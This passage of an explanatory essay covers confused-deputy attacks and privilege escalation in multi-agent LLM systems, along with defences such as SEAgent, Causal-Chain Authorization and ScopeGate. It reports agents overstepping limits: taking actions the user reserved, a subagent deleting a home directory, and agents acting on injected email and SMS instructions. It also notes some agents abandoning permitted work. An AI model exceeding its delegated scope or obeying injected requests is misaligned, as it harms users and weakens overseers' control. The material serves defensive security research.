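An agent can also get around a restriction by asking an agent without that restriction to act for it. Computer scientists call a version of this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from a story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* about a company that rented out computer time.

A company had a compiler that could write to its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing information with debugging output.

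The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. Since the user had no capability for the billing file, they could not direct the debugging output to it.

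*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the equivalent for agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a requester and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when:

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

If an employee without access to the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary and the agent looks it up, both conditions hold. The definition also applies when the requester is another agent.

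Surapani and colleagues describe how this could lead to an unwanted payment. A user asks an orchestrator agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it was only supposed to read the inbox. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

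The event log would show the finance agent calling the payment tool, which is exactly its job. The parent field shows that the orchestrator asked for it, but that isn't suspicious by itself. A manager that may not call `addition` is supposed to get sums by asking the calculator. The specification therefore needs a second table, which lists the tools that each agent may reach through others:

| Agent | Tool | May call it directly | May request it from another agent |
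|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | `addition` | No | Yes |
| Invoice reader | `pay_invoice` | No | No |

An auditor can use this table to trace each call back through its parents and flag any agent in the chain that should not have requested it. This works only if the log's parent links are intact.

### When limits get lost between agents

A subagent can exceed its assigned role even if no agent is malicious, because an instruction may lose its limits as it passes between agents. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a July 2026 case in which a Codex user asked an agent to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

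One benchmark has 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval. For example, the agent might have to draft a referral letter without faxing it, although the fax tool is available. The tasks contain no attacks. A single agent took reserved actions in at most 1 percent of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.6 to 0.8 percent. When supervisors handed out the work, the rate was 2.7 percent with one level of supervision and 19.8 percent with three.

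The supervised teams also completed more tasks, 97.1 percent compared with 86.1 percent for the networks. Teams with more levels also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the losses. Still, it gives developers a good reason to pass on the user's exact wording and avoid unnecessary levels.

Testing a model by itself won't reveal these breaches. A team with a strong lead and weaker workers took reserved actions in 12.5 percent of tasks, compared with 0.6 percent for a team made up only of the strong model.

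### Following a request through a graph

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a defence that checks the whole chain of requests before a tool runs. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets the rules and the agents can't change them.

Their main example has an SMS agent that handles text messages and a settings agent that manages the phone:

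1. The user asks the SMS agent to read a new message. SEAgent starts a graph with an arrow from the user to the SMS agent.
2. The message says to ask the settings agent to uninstall Slack, a chat app. The SMS agent forwards the request, and SEAgent adds an arrow between the two agents.
3. The settings agent requests `Uninstall_App`. SEAgent adds the tool to the graph with "Slack" as its argument.
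4. SEAgent compares the path with its rules and blocks the call before it runs.

The path at that point looks like this:

```text
user → SMS agent → settings agent → Uninstall_App (Slack)
```

A table of grants would have allowed the call, because uninstalling apps is part of the settings agent's job. SEAgent can refuse it because its rules also cover what came earlier in the path. To avoid writing a separate rule for every agent and tool, the researchers use labels:

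| What gets the label | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool, agent or database | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |
| Tool or database | Privacy | General, personal |

A tool's integrity and privacy labels describe the result it returns. Each rule specifies a response, a path in the graph and a condition on the labels. The rule against confused deputies blocks every path, of any length, from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. In the phone example, it would apply only if the administrator had labelled the SMS agent as unfiltered. If the SMS agent is trusted, a different rule is needed, which blocks paths from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content, such as a text message, to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high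 sensitivity.

A rule can also make SEAgent ask the user instead of refusing. That would often be better, because the second rule would block a rent payment even when the user had asked the agent to read the landlord's message and pay the rent it mentions.

None of the attacks in two benchmarks of hidden instructions succeeded against SEAgent. On one of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.1 percent of the time. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in a set of ordinary single-agent tasks, both after an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unfiltered.

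There is much less evidence on confused deputies. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them, so they used a case study in which a malicious browser agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request. Ji and colleagues also measured how well teams of agents worked with SEAgent, but they switched off the labels and rules for that test, so it is unknown how many legitimate requests between agents the rules would block.

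SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their limits only when hostile input pushes them to. If a trusted invoice reader asks the finance agent for a payment on its own, with no outside content involved, neither rule matches, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids. To catch this case, a developer has to add a rule that names the invoice reader and the payment tool.

### The same call from a different source

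Sometimes the caller, tool and arguments are all correct, but the request came from the wrong source. Suppose a finance agent pays invoice 17 in two runs, once because the user asked it to and once because of instructions in an email. A check based only on the call can't distinguish the two runs, so it will either block the proper payment or allow the improper one.

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this with matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end in the same irreversible action, but only one has a valid justification. The paper compares five defences on a benchmark of five families of such pairs.

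Filters that look for suspicious keywords couldn't separate any pairs. A language model given the user's input and the action separated the two families in which the user's intent was visible, but none of the other three. In a further test, three models varied in their results on ambiguous requests, but all scored near zero when the difference lay in what one agent had delegated to another or in whether the chain of requests could be verified. In the unverifiable cases, they mostly allowed the action, which is the more dangerous mistake. A stronger model probably wouldn't fix this, because the necessary information was missing from the input.

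The paper's own method, Causal-Chain Authorization, does receive it. It checks four things:

- whether the request began with an authenticated user
- whether each delegation covered the action
- whether the audit trail is complete
- whether the action fits what the user asked for

It separated all five families and took 0.1 milliseconds per check. The perfect score depends on the benchmark's assumptions, above all that the records about the chain are trustworthy. Many real logs don't record who authorised an agent, so a developer would first have to collect this information and protect it from the agents.

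A valid chain can also contain false information. If the user asks for a payment and a trusted agent supplies the wrong account number, every link is still valid. The method doesn't evaluate conditions either, so it can't enforce an instruction to pay only if the goods have arrived.

### Can permissions follow the task?

If software could give each agent exactly the permissions its current task requires, many of these breaches would not happen. Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether that is realistic.

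Kanchi thinks assignments change too quickly for access policies to match them: "No organization re-issues access policies per ticket". Companies let an engineer restart any server and rely on procedures to keep the engineer away from other teams' servers. On this view, an agent should keep to its assignment even if nothing would stop it from going beyond it.

Bhushan (2026), who designs access systems for companies, takes the opposite position in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. He wants every agent in a chain to receive a short-lived credential that is narrower than the previous agent's. The system would then check the task, the resource and the delegation history at each call. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and tries to authorise only the operations that a user's task implies. Its evaluation set contains 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them.

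*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined common frameworks: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, all of them limit which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account for a refund, are allowed, which leaves that check to the developer.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares the values with lists and limits that a person wrote in advance. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted to ScopeGate's refusals. The tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount. ScopeGate makes permissions much narrower, but its lists stay the same throughout a conversation instead of changing with each task.

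The best evidence on narrowing permissions step by step comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested a defence that passes a shrinking set of permissions down the chain of agents, much as Bhushan recommends. It blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls that a task required and lowered the completion rate by up to 36.3 percentage points. This was one implementation, and a better one might lower completion less. Comparing each call with the user's original request worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions for all six model configurations and lowered the overall completion rate by 1.6 points.

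Relying on the agents has its own problems, as the 19.2 percent in AuthorizationBench suggests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that some models explored so broadly that they ran into access restrictions on their first step, while others abandoned work they were allowed to do. Kanchi concludes that enforcement has to happen outside the model.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Kanchi's monitor leaves the permissions alone and looks up the current assignment at each call. Nobody has to issue a new access policy if the ticket system already records who owns what. In effect, the agent can then act only within its task, as Bhushan wants. What remains in dispute is how to handle limits that no program can look up:

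| Where the limit is written | What can check a call against it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket system or rota | A lookup of the current owner | The record may be outdated or ambiguous |
| An operator's lists of accounts and amounts | A fixed program such as ScopeGate | The lists don't change with the task |
| The user's request | A comparison with the original wording | Somebody, or a model, has to interpret the wording |
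| Nowhere | Only the agent's own judgement | It varies between models and situations |

A developer should move as many limits as possible into the first two rows, starting with payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The monitor should read the record when the agent makes the call, because an assignment may have changed since the agent made its plan.

AISI's agents were in the last row. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. For its cyber tests, it is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a test.
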